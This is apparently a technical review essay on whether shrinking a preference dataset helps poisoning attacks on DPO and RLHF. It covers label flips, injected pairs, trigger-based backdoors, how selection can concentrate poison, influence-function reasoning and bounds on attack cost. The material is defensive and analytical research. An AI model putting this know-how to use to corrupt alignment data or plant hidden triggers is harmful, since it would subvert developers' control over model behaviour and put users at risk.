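# Does shrinking a preference dataset make poisoning attacks more effective?

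## Preference pairs, poisoning and the ways a dataset can shrink

Preference poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the comparisons used to align a language model. Developers first train the model on large amounts of ordinary text, then align it, which means adjusting its answers towards what people want. They do this with preference pairs, each of which is a prompt with two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Public collections hold tens or hundreds of thousands of pairs. Developers increasingly train on a small selected part of their data, partly to save computing and partly because a tenth of the pairs can do about as well as all of them, as Qi, Xu and Jin found in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025). But an attacker who controls 300 pairs in a pool of 60,000 would see their share rise from 0.5% to 5% if developers cut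 the pool to 6,000 and kept all 300.

Whether shrinking a preference dataset helps a poisoning attack depends on how the data shrink and what the attacker wants. Random removal takes out poisoned and clean pairs at the same rate, so the poisoned share stays the same while the number of poisoned pairs falls, which probably hurts the attacker if it has any effect. Selection by score can help or hurt the attacker. It raises the poisoned share if the scoring rule happens to rate poisoned pairs highly, or if the attacker has learned to make pairs that score well. A developer who starts with a small dataset and then lets outsiders add to it is even worse off, at least in terms of the poisoned share. The attacker's goal matters because clean data do almost nothing to counteract a hidden behaviour that appears only on a rare cue, whereas an attack on everyday answers has to outweigh the clean data.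 Few studies test preference pairs directly, and much of the evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates single responses and never sees a rejected one.

### How a pair trains a model

Suppose a prompt asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. One response gives a workable method and the other advises buying a new shirt. A labeller marks the method as chosen. The label carries an order and no amount, so developers need some assumption that turns orderings into quantities a computer can optimise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every response a hidden reward and ties the probability of each choice to the difference between the two rewards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, build on this model, which in compact form reads:

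$$\Pr(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, $\succ$ means "beats", $r^*(x,y)$ is the hidden reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\Delta$ is the first response's lead in reward. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A lead of 2 gives 88%, so honest labellers still pick the worse response about 12 times in 100. Because some wrong-looking labels are normal in this kind of data, a deliberately wrong one does not stand out.

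Nobody observes $r^*$. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older of two common methods, developers train a separate reward model to estimate it, by minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $D$ is the preference dataset, $y_w$ the chosen response, $y_l$ the rejected one, $r_\phi$ the reward model, $\phi$ its adjustable parameters, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the pairs in $D$. The quantity inside $\sigma$ is the margin: how much higher the model scores the chosen response than the rejected one. It is negative when the model disagrees with the label. Once the reward model is ready, the language model writes responses of its own, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the language model towards high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where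 it started. A poisoned pair thus reaches the language model at one remove.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) cuts out the reward model. Its derivation starts from the same goal, high reward with a penalty for drift, for which the best possible model has a known form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\Big)$$

The term $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally the language model as it stood before preference training, $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The constant $Z(x)$ would be very expensive to compute, but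 it depends only on the prompt, and Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. So it cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{g_\theta(y_w)}{g_\theta(y_l)}\Big)\Big], \qquad g_\theta(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

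with $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training, $\theta$ for its parameters and $g_\theta(y)$ for the factor by which training has multiplied the probability of response $y$. The quantity inside $\sigma$ is again a margin. It measures how much training has raised the chosen response relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model.

This loss can give a pair more weight when an attacker swaps its label. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, and Rafailov and colleagues show that the size of a pair's effect on the update is proportional to $\sigma(-\text{margin})$. A pair with a margin of 2 has a weight of 0.12. Swapping its label changes the margin to −2, raises the weight to 0.88 and reverses the direction of its effect. So once the model has learned to favour the correct response by this margin, the pair has about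 seven times as large an effect with the wrong label as with the right one. At the start of DPO, the model is identical to its reference, so every margin is zero and every pair has the same weight of one half.

### What an attacker can put in

Attacks on preference data fall into two broad types, which Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) call label flips and data injection in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*. A label flip swaps the chosen and rejected responses in an existing pair. The dataset's size and wording stay the same, so anyone who inspects only the text finds nothing new, but the attacker is limited to comparisons already in the pool. Data injection adds new or rewritten pairs to the pool, which can contain anything the attacker can write or elicit from a model.

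A careless annotator who clicks on the wrong response also flips a label, and a single honest mistake is statistically indistinguishable from a single malicious flip. Many flips together look different, because honest mistakes scatter over many topics and partly cancel, while an attacker picks pairs that all push the model in the same direction.

The other distinction is whether the attack has a trigger. A backdoor is a behaviour that training data teach a model to show only in response to a trigger, such as a particular word or phrase in the input. *POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of poisoned preference training, uses two backdoors. The first, content injection, rewrites the chosen response to mention a company or a political subject, so that the trained model brings it up whenever the trigger appears. The second, alignment deterioration, pairs the trigger with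 swapped labels, so that the model becomes, for example, less truthful or less helpful when the trigger appears. It combines a label flip with an edited prompt, as backdoors in preference data often do.

An untriggered attack aims to change a model's behaviour in ordinary use. The attack in *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024), for example, was meant to make a model mention a chosen company or group more often, in a chosen tone. The poisoned pairs were mixed with the original ones, which still trained the reward model to favour an ordinary answer to the same prompts. Such clean pairs counteract the poison, and a smaller dataset has fewer of them. But clean pairs rarely contain a backdoor's trigger, so they do little to train the model's response to it. Removing clean data should therefore affect a backdoor attack less, though this reasoning needs experimental support.

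### Who can plant it

Annotators are the most obvious people who could poison a preference dataset. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) consider a paid labeller who writes prompts, receives two responses to each from the model and deliberately marks the more harmful one as better. This attacker does not write the responses and cannot control the later stage of RLHF, in which the reward model scores responses. It is realistic to assume that one person controls both prompt and label, because in the Anthropic dataset that they poisoned, the person who chose each prompt also ranked the two responses to it. Giving those two jobs to different people would be a simple way to make this attack harder.

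Users who give feedback have less power. The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) has an ordinary account and can only write prompts and vote responses up or down. The model writes every response, so the attacker has to find prompts that produce the wanted response some of the time and then upvote it. Such votes are used in training at least sometimes. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* says that the company's April 25, 2025 model update included a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users. A thumbs-up on one response does not make a preference pair, because there is no rejected response to compare it with. Hillel and colleagues therefore tested both a training method that takes single votes and DPO, which needs pairs.

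Uploaders of public datasets have the most freedom, because they supply the prompt, responses and label together. Commercial data vendors are in much the same position. Human comparisons are expensive to collect, so many developers train on public collections instead, and Baumgärtner and colleagues exploit this in their attack. Developers have difficulty noticing poisoned pairs because, as Fu and colleagues point out, a model's owner relies on human annotators or another company's model for labels and usually lacks the full history of how each pair was produced.

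Theorists assume an attacker with more knowledge and control than any of these people would have. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who knows the clean dataset and the training method, and looks for the smallest number of pairs to add so that the trained model ends up within a fixed distance of a target model. It also covers the case in which there is no clean data and the attacker writes the whole dataset. Yang and colleagues study the corresponding problem for flips, where the attacker looks for the fewest labels to swap. Such attackers represent a worst case, which is useful for bounding what a real one could do.

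### Three ways to end up with less data

In random subsampling, a developer starts with a pool (all the pairs available before any removal) that already contains poisoned pairs, and randomly selects a smaller set from it. Every pair, poisoned or clean, has the same chance of being selected.

In scored selection the pool also contains poison, but a selector, which is a rule or model, picks the pairs used for training. In the method of Qi and colleagues, a typical example, an already aligned model computes the DPO margin of every pair, and training uses the pairs with the smallest margins. Here the attacker may have some influence over what is selected. Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection*, study a data supplier who cannot alter the selector or see which records it kept, but who can score candidate records on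 a copy of it and submit the highest-scoring ones. Their experiments concern supervised fine-tuning, though the setup described here does not depend on it.

In the remaining case, the dataset is already small when the attacker adds pairs to it. The developer may have selected 6,000 good pairs from a clean pool, or never had more, and then accepts new pairs from user feedback or a vendor's next delivery. These new pairs don't go through a selection step before training. Papers on small datasets and papers on selection tend to conflate this case with the other two, but the arithmetic is quite different.

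### Counting poison

Four quantities distinguish the cases. The poison count is the number of poisoned pairs in the training data, and the poison rate is their share of that data. A larger count can come with a lower rate. Baumgärtner and colleagues added 3,500 poisoned pairs to one public collection and 2,000 to another, but the poison rate was 1% in the first and 4.6% in the second because the first collection was about eight times as large. The retention rate is the share of the pool's poisoned examples that the selector keeps. Ren and colleagues call it the survival rate, and Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, call it the Poisoning Retention Rate. The enrichment factor is the poison rate after selection divided by the poison rate before it.

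Write $N$ for the size of the pool, $K$ for the number of pairs kept, $P$ for the poisoned pairs in the pool and $Q$ for the poisoned pairs among those kept. Then

$$\text{enrichment factor} = \frac{Q/K}{P/N} = \frac{Q}{P}\cdot\frac{N}{K}$$

which is the retention rate divided by the fraction of the pool that survives. A factor above 1 means that selection has concentrated the poison.

Take a pool of 60,000 pairs with 300 poisoned ones, a poison rate of 0.5%, and a developer who keeps 6,000.

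| Route to the training set | Pairs in training | Poison count | Poison rate | Retention rate | Enrichment factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reduction | 60,000 | 300 | 0.5% | 100% | 1 |
| Random choice | 6,000 | about 30 | about 0.5% | about 10% | about 1 |
| Selector drops four poisoned pairs in five | 6,000 | 60 | 1% | 20% | 2 |
| Selector keeps every poisoned pair | 6,000 | 300 | 5% | 100% | 10 |
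| Attacker adds 300 pairs to 6,000 clean ones | 6,300 | 300 | 4.8% | does not apply | does not apply |

If the kept pairs are chosen at random, the number of poisoned pairs among them follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. Its mean is $KP/N = 30$ and its standard deviation is about 5, so 19 out of 20 draws keep between roughly 20 and 40 poisoned pairs, a poisoning rate between 0.33% and 0.67%. The rate varies more when fewer pairs are kept. With 600 pairs kept, the expected count is 3, but about one draw in twenty contains no poisoned pairs, and about one in twelve contains at least 6, which is at least double the expected rate.

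A selector that discards 80% of the poisoned pairs but 90% of all pairs doubles the poison rate, even though fewer poisoned pairs remain. To keep the rate from rising, it would have to retain no more than 10% of the poisoned pairs, the same fraction it retains of the whole pool. Li and colleagues observed the same effect in supervised fine-tuning data. Selecting by quality removed harmful examples, but with one method their share of the remaining data could rise because benign examples were removed at a higher rate.

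An attacker who adds pairs after selection needs fewer of them to reach a given poisoning rate. Reaching 5% takes about 3,160 added pairs if the developer trains on a clean pool of 60,000, and about 316 if the developer trains on 6,000. This tenfold reduction helps the attacker if the attack's success depends on the rate. However, Hillel and colleagues cite earlier findings that the count can matter more than the rate. If success depends on the count, the 316 pairs would have worked nearly as well in the full pool, and shrinking the dataset helps the attacker little. Random selection from an already poisoned pool leaves the rate unchanged and cuts the count by a factor of ten, so it would weaken the attack only if success depends on the count.

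The number of poisoned examples a model trains on also depends on the length of training. One pass over the full pool includes 300 poisoned examples, and one pass over a random tenth includes about 30. But a developer who keeps the number of training steps fixed will go through the smaller set ten times, so the model will still train on poisoned examples about 300 times, with the same 30 or so pairs repeated. An experiment that shrinks a dataset has to fix either the number of passes or the number of steps, and the choice may affect the result.

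Enrichment has a ceiling. The selector cannot keep more poisoned pairs than the pool contains, and it cannot keep more than $K$ pairs of any kind, so

$$\text{enrichment factor} \le \min\!\left(\frac{N}{K},\ \frac{N}{P}\right)$$

that is, the smaller of pool size over kept size and one over the initial poison rate. In the example these are 10 and 200, so the limit is 10, and the selector that keeps every poisoned pair reaches it. Real selectors can reach it too. In one of the tests by Ren and colleagues, on supervised data that taught a model to write insecure code, the pool held 1,488 records, of which 93 were poisoned, and the selector kept 223. All 93 were among them. The poison rate went from about 6% to 42%, an enrichment factor of 6.67, which is exactly 1,488 divided by 223. The other limit takes over only when the developer keeps fewer pairs than the attacker planted. A developer who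 cut the pool of 60,000 down to 200 could in principle end up with nothing but poison, at an enrichment factor of 200.

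## What theory says about the weight of one pair

How much a tenfold rise in the poison rate helps an attacker depends on how far each poisoned pair moves the trained model. In theory, the weight of a single pair is inversely proportional to the size of the dataset. The effect of a group of poisoned pairs also depends on whether the clean pairs train the behaviour under attack. Nearly all the theorems concern models that are linear in a fixed set of features, so they are more useful for explaining why an attack should get easier or harder than for predicting how many pairs it takes to corrupt a real language model.

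### The influence of one example

Statisticians measure an example's weight with an influence function, a tool that Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted to modern machine learning. Take a model with parameters $\theta$, trained on $n$ examples by minimising their average loss, and call the best parameters $\hat\theta$. Now give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ and train again. The influence of $z$ is the rate at which the best parameters change as $\epsilon$ grows from zero:

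$$\mathcal{I}(z) = \frac{d\hat\theta_{\epsilon,z}}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta), \qquad H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla^2_\theta L(z_i,\hat\theta)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$ describes how strongly, and in which direction, the example's own loss changes as the parameters move. The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, measures how sharply that loss curves upwards around the optimum. The formula follows from the average gradient being zero at the optimum. The extra weight adds $\epsilon\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$ to that gradient, and the parameters shift until the resulting change in the average gradient, roughly $H$ times the shift, cancels the added term.

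In an average over $n$ examples, each has a weight of $1/n$. Removing $z$ therefore amounts to setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, which gives

$$\hat\theta_{-z} - \hat\theta \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

where $\hat\theta_{-z}$ stands for the best parameters without $z$. Because $H$ is an average, it stays about the same if a developer keeps a random subset of the data, and so does the gradient of $z$. Only the factor $1/n$ changes. If the developer goes from 60,000 pairs to 6,000, each remaining pair moves the model about ten times as far as before.

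Shrinking the dataset increases the weight of clean and poisoned pairs alike, so the increase alone does not determine whether an attack becomes more effective. A random tenth of the pool contains about 30 of the original 300 poisoned pairs, each with ten times the weight, so their combined effect is about the same as before. If a selector keeps a tenth of the pool but includes all 300 poisoned pairs, their combined effect is ten times as large. To a first approximation, then, the total effect of the poison is proportional to the poison rate.

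Adding up individual influences is an approximation that ignores how a large group of poisoned pairs changes $H$. The formula also requires a smooth, strictly convex loss, which has a single lowest point, and training must reach that point. Koh and Liang found that its estimates closely matched the results of actual retraining for logistic regression on images of handwritten digits. Neural networks violate both conditions. Koh and Liang therefore fitted a convex approximation around the point where training had stopped, and the estimates remained useful for a small image network. The formula is much harder to apply to a large language model after one or two passes of preference training.

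Koh and Liang interpret $H^{-1}$ as reflecting the resistance of the other examples. If an example pushes the model in a direction in which the rest of the data hardly vary, moving that way barely raises the loss on the other examples, so the push moves the model further. A backdoor is an extreme case because clean data hardly ever contain its rare trigger.

### Limits on what one bad record can do

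Robust statistics, the study of estimation from partly bad data, usually starts from a contamination model. Instead of the true distribution $P$, the data come from

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,P + \varepsilon\,C$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the contaminated share and $C$ can be any distribution at all. The influence function goes back to the statistician Frank Hampel, whose version puts all of $C$ on a single point, as *Robust Variable Selection in High-dimensional Nonparametric Additive Model* (2025) recounts. An estimator has bounded influence if no point, however extreme, can have an unlimited effect on it. The mean fails this test, because a typing error in one income can drag the average of a whole town to any value. The median passes.

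The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest share of bad records that can move its estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. For the mean, one bad record is enough, so the breakdown point approaches zero as the sample grows. For the median it is one half, so the number of bad records needed grows with the dataset, from about 3,000 in a dataset of 6,000 values to about 30,000 in a dataset of 60,000.

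Random label flips in preference data behave similarly. Suppose honest labellers prefer the better of two responses with probability $p$, and a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is then swapped at random. The better response wins with probability $(1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p)$. With $p = 88\%$, which corresponds to a reward lead of 2 in the Bradley-Terry model, and 5% of labels swapped, it wins 84% of the time and the estimated lead falls to about 1.7. The lead disappears only when half the labels are swapped. These results don't depend on the number of comparisons, though more comparisons make the estimate less noisy.

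What can a single malicious pair do to a logistic preference loss? If a reward model is linear, with parameters $\theta$, and $u$ is the difference between the feature vectors of the chosen and rejected responses, the pair's margin is $\theta^\top u$ and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\,\sigma(-\theta^\top u)\;u$$

The factor $\sigma(-\theta^\top u)$ always lies between 0 and 1, so even a badly wrong label can raise it to at most 1. Under a squared-error loss, the corresponding factor would grow with the size of the error. The vector $u$ is not bounded, however, so a pair with a wrong label and a very large feature difference has a very large gradient. *Robust and Efficient Estimation in Ordinal Response Models* (2022) reports something similar for models of ordered answers, such as star ratings. In those models, influence appears unbounded only close to maximum likelihood, the principle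 from which the usual preference losses also come.

An attacker who injects pairs can partly control $u$, which could make injection more effective than flipping labels. In practice the advantage is smaller than the formula implies, because language models rescale their internal features at every layer and training code often caps the size of each update.

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, extended this analysis to DPO, treating flipped labels as contamination. They found that as the model becomes more certain that a label is wrong, the pair's weight levels off at a constant above zero. DPO therefore limits the influence of a wrong label, but the labels the model is most certain are wrong have the most influence. Statisticians call a method redescending if the influence of an outlier eventually falls back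 to zero. *A Unified Representation of Density-Power-Based Divergences Reducible to M-Estimation* (2025) recommends this property because it lets an estimator ignore large outliers. Fujisawa and colleagues proved that DPO and the four variants they examined all lack it. Their own alternative loss has it and belongs with the defences.

### What one flip does in DPO

For one class of models, the effect of a label flip has an exact and surprisingly simple form, which Yang and colleagues derive for DPO with a log-linear policy. In such a model every response has a fixed feature vector $\psi(x,y)$, and training adjusts only the weights $\theta$ on those features:

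$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(\psi(x,y)^\top\theta\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(\psi(x,y')^\top\theta\big)}$$

Write $\Delta\psi = \psi(x,y_w) - \psi(x,y_l)$ for the feature difference between the chosen and rejected responses. The denominator is the same for both responses, so it cancels from the margin, which becomes

$$m = \beta\,(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})^\top\Delta\psi$$

if the reference model is also log-linear, with weights $\theta_{\text{ref}}$. The loss for this pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, and its gradient is

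$$g = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\Delta\psi$$

Now swap the label. The margin changes sign and so does the feature difference, which gives the gradient

$$\tilde g = \beta\,\sigma(m)\,\Delta\psi$$

Subtracting the first from the second shows what the flip has changed:

$$\tilde g - g = \beta\,\big[\sigma(m)+\sigma(-m)\big]\,\Delta\psi = \beta\,\Delta\psi$$

The bracket equals 1 for every margin $m$, so flipping the label changes the summed gradient by the same amount whatever the parameters are. The flip removes the correct label's contribution and adds the wrong label's. At a margin of 2, these contributions have weights of 0.12 and 0.88.

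If an attacker flips a set $F$ of pairs, the gradient summed over the dataset shifts by $\beta\sum_{i\in F}\Delta\psi_i$. Dividing by $n$ gives the shift in the average gradient:

$$\frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{i\in F}\Delta\psi_i = \beta\cdot\frac{|F|}{n}\cdot\overline{\Delta\psi}_F$$

where $|F|$ is the number of flips and $\overline{\Delta\psi}_F$ their average feature difference. The shift is the flip rate times a vector that depends on which pairs the attacker chose, and the choice matters a great deal. If all the feature differences point the same way, 100 flips shift the gradient 100 times as far as one. If they are at right angles to one another, 100 flips shift it only ten times as far, and it would take 10,000 to match 100 aligned flips. This is why a few deliberate flips can outweigh many honest mistakes.

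The same algebra yields a minimum price for an attack. Suppose the attacker wants training to end at particular weights $\theta^\dagger$. Let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the clean loss at that point, summed over all pairs. Training stops where the total gradient is zero, so the flips have to cancel $g^\dagger$. Yang and colleagues assume feature vectors of length at most 1, which means that $\Delta\psi$ has a length of at most 2 and a single flip can cancel at most $2\beta$. Hence

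$$|F| \;\ge\; \frac{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert}{2\beta}$$

If the clean pairs consistently favour a different answer from the attacker's, multiplying their number by ten makes $g^\dagger$ about ten times as long and raises the minimum number of flips about tenfold, so the bound amounts to a minimum flip rate.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the algebra holds for a trained model. They built small problems from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which contains comparisons between human-written answers, and used features from a small frozen language model. In one problem with 50 pairs, their algorithms found the right seven labels to flip, or 14% of the total. The retrained model ended at a distance of 0.012 from the target policy and 0.224 from the policy that clean labels produced. Because they had constructed the target so that seven flips would reach it, the experiment confirms the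 mechanism but gives little evidence about how many flips a harmful target would require.

In a neural network, the features change during training. Yang and colleagues show that a flip still changes the gradient by exactly $\beta$ times the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. But that difference now depends on the parameters, so a flip has a different effect early in training than later. The loss is also no longer convex, so flips that cancel the gradient at the attacker's target create a point where training can stop, but don't guarantee that training will reach it. In RLHF, the identity holds for a linear reward model, without the factor $\beta$, but it doesn't cover what reinforcement learning then does with the corrupted reward.

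### When the count governs and when the rate does

The results so far all suggest that the poison rate is what matters. But they assume that training runs until the clean and poisoned pairs balance, and that the clean pairs counteract the attack. A simplified argument shows what happens in ordinary gradient training when these assumptions don't hold, treating training as a sum of small updates and ignoring changes in the learning rate.

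At each step, the developer averages the gradients of a batch of $B$ pairs and moves the parameters by the learning rate $\eta$ times that average. A pair therefore contributes $\eta/B$ times its gradient whenever it comes up. If the data contain $Q$ poisoned pairs and training makes $E$ passes, the poison contributes in total

$$\text{push} \approx \frac{\eta}{B}\,E\,Q\,\bar g$$

where $\bar g$ is the average gradient of a poisoned pair over the run. The size of the dataset does not appear. In a larger dataset, each batch contains less poison, but a pass has proportionally more batches, and the two effects cancel.

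When an attack targets everyday answers, such as by making a model praise a company, the $n-Q$ clean pairs counteract the $Q$ poisoned ones. The combined effect of the clean pairs grows with the dataset, and the model settles where the two effects balance. That point depends on the ratio of $Q$ to $n-Q$, so the poison rate is the relevant number. Doubling both the clean and the poisoned pairs doesn't change the balance, but removing half the clean pairs helps the attacker.

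If no clean pair contains the trigger, however, clean pairs have no gradient along the direction in parameter space that links the trigger to the behaviour. The attack then works once the poisoned pairs have pushed the model far enough in that direction. In one pass at a fixed batch size and learning rate, the total push depends on the number of poisoned pairs, and removing clean pairs does not help the attacker.

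Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved that, under their assumptions, a single poisoned example can plant a backdoor in a classification or regression model if the example is extreme enough. In their linear classifier, the required strength grows with the number of clean examples to the extent that those examples overlap with the poison's direction. If there is no overlap, the required strength does not depend on the number of clean examples. They did not study whether a filter would catch such an example. A preference pair made of ordinary text also has much less room to be extreme than an arbitrary vector of numbers.

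Training length can turn a dependence on count into a dependence on rate. If a developer fixes the number of steps $S$ instead of the number of passes, then $E = SB/n$, and the push becomes

$$\text{push} \approx \eta\,S\,\frac{Q}{n}\,\bar g$$

A smaller clean dataset now helps the attacker even if nothing opposes the trigger. In the earlier 60,000-pair example, the two ways of training compare as follows.

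| Training data | Poisoned pairs seen in one pass | Poisoned pairs seen with the full pool's number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full pool of 60,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Random 6,000 | about 30 | about 300 |
| Selected 6,000, all poison kept | 300 | 3,000 |

A model learns less from seeing one pair ten times than from seeing ten different pairs. As it learns a poisoned pair, the pair's margin grows and its weight shrinks. With only 30 distinct pairs, the model may also memorise their wording instead of learning that the trigger matters. Showing it 300 poisoned pairs ten times each, for 3,000 views in total, should therefore help the attacker more than showing each pair once, but by less than a factor of ten.

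A more serious weakness of the argument is that clean pairs do affect triggered prompts, because a triggered prompt is mostly ordinary text. If clean pairs teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, the refusal will carry over to dangerous requests that contain a trigger. The poison then has to teach an exception strong enough to override the general rule. If the clean pairs give refusal a lead of 2 on such prompts, the trigger has to add more than 2 in the other direction. As long as honest labellers disagree about 12% of the time, extra clean pairs bring the lead closer to 2 but not beyond it. Clean data therefore make the attack harder, but past a certain amount, adding more hardly increases the difficulty. The number of poisoned pairs would still be the main factor, though a dataset too small to teach the general rule properly would be easier to poison.

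Many theoretical models also add a penalty that pulls the parameters back towards their starting point. If the developer adds a fixed penalty to the sum of the losses, as in the log-linear models above, each poisoned pair has the same weight against the penalty whatever the size of the dataset, and the effect of an unopposed trigger depends on the number of poisoned pairs. If the developer adds it to the average loss, each poisoned pair has a weight of only $1/n$ against the penalty, and the effect depends on the poisoning rate. Two analyses of the same attack can disagree only because they add the penalty differently.

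*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) solves a case between pure count and pure rate. The model is a single artificial neuron with a linear part and a squared part, trained with squared error to tell two classes apart. The attacker adds a trigger of strength $\alpha$ to a share $\pi$ of one class and relabels those examples. The trigger strength needed for a given attack success rate is proportional to $\pi^{-1/2}$ if the neuron can use only its linear part, and to $\pi^{-1/4}$ if it can also adapt its squared part to the data.

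The difference comes from how each part responds to the trigger. The poison tilts the linear part by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha$, and the trigger moves an input a distance $\alpha$ along that tilt, so the total effect is proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. The squared part gains a curvature proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$ and responds to the square of the trigger, so its total effect is proportional to $\pi\alpha^4$. Cutting the data to a tenth while keeping all the poison raises $\pi$ tenfold, which lets the attacker use a trigger about 3.2 times weaker in the linear case and about 1.8 times weaker in the adaptive one. Simulations with data modelled on three image datasets matched both powers.

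Seddik and Seddik offer this as a mechanism for Souly and colleagues' finding that a nearly constant number of malicious documents can backdoor language models trained on very different amounts of text. It explains only part of that finding. Seddik and Seddik's formulas describe unlimited data, so they include the proportion of poisoned examples but not the number. If the number stays constant while the dataset grows 10,000-fold, the formula still requires a trigger ten times as strong. One reason is that clean examples in their model vary along the trigger's direction, which weakens the trigger's effect. For the image experiments, they chose the direction with the most natural variation to keep the trigger hidden. This weakening would be smaller for a trigger word that never occurs in the clean prompts.

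Many real attacks fall between the two extremes, and their success depends on the poison rate among the pairs that bear on the behaviour. An attacker who flips labels on questions about one medicine competes mainly with the clean pairs about that medicine. If 40 of the pool's 60,000 pairs are about that medicine, flipping 20 of them poisons half of the relevant data, even though the overall poison rate is 0.03%. A selector that happens to drop the 20 clean ones helps this attacker more than one that removes 50,000 pairs on other subjects. To plant a backdoor with label flips alone, an attacker has to find a rare feature already in the pool and use it as the trigger.

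### Bounds on the cost of an attack

Nika and colleagues worked out how many injected pairs are enough to bring a model close to a chosen target policy. For RLHF with a linear reward and single responses, one of their results is

$$\text{pairs needed} \;\le\; \left\lceil \frac{\lambda\,\lVert\omega^\dagger\rVert^2 + 2\,\bar n\,\lVert\omega^\dagger\rVert}{0.278}\right\rceil$$

where $\bar n$ is the number of clean pairs, $\lambda$ the strength of a penalty on the reward parameters, and $\omega^\dagger$ a set of reward parameters that leads to the target policy. The constant 0.278 is the largest value of $x/(1+e^x)$ and reflects the limited pull of one logistic example. The bound grows in proportion to the clean data, and so does their corresponding bound for DPO. This is what the simplified argument predicts, because a target policy specifies the answer to every prompt and the clean pairs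 bear on many of those answers.

However, the bound is loose. With 60,000 clean pairs, reward parameters of length 1 and a negligible penalty, it is about 431,000 poisoned pairs, or seven for every clean one. Baumgärtner and colleagues used poison rates of 1% to 5%, but they only wanted to make a model mention something more often, which is far easier than reproducing an entire policy.

These results are upper bounds, so they show only that a certain number of poisoned pairs is enough for an attack. They don't prove that the attacker needs more pairs as the dataset grows, although Yang and colleagues summarise them that way. Nika and colleagues do have a lower bound for DPO, but it subtracts the number of clean pairs, so it becomes negative and uninformative once the clean dataset is large. They conclude that DPO is harder to poison than RLHF when the target is far from the reference model.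 This comparison uses the same lower bound, so it too applies mainly to small datasets or very distant targets. With no clean data, the number of poisoned pairs needed against DPO depends on the penalty and on the distance between the target and the reference model.

Their proofs also assume that the attacker can find two responses with any desired feature difference, which someone writing actual text cannot reliably do. The proofs use many identical poisoned pairs, and thousands of identical pairs would be easy to spot. Neural networks add a common complication, because their features change during training.

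By contrast, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, found that a large dataset can reduce the number of label flips an attack needs. They start with an existing attack and ask whether fewer flips could produce the same reward model. With $d$ fixed features, the labels of all $n$ pairs affect the trained reward model only through $d$ weighted sums. If $n$ is much larger than $d$, many different sets of flips give the same sums, and the attacker can look for the set with the fewest flips. If $d$ is at least $n$, different sets of labels generally give different sums, so the attacker can't save any flips. The search is a convex optimisation problem, which a computer can solve efficiently.

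They also derive a minimum for how much an attacker must change the labels. The bound uses the vector of intended label changes, projected onto the subspace that the features can express. When the attack is measured by the total amount of label change, that total must be at least the squared length of the projected vector divided by its largest entry. With few features and many pairs, the projection can be much smaller than the original vector.

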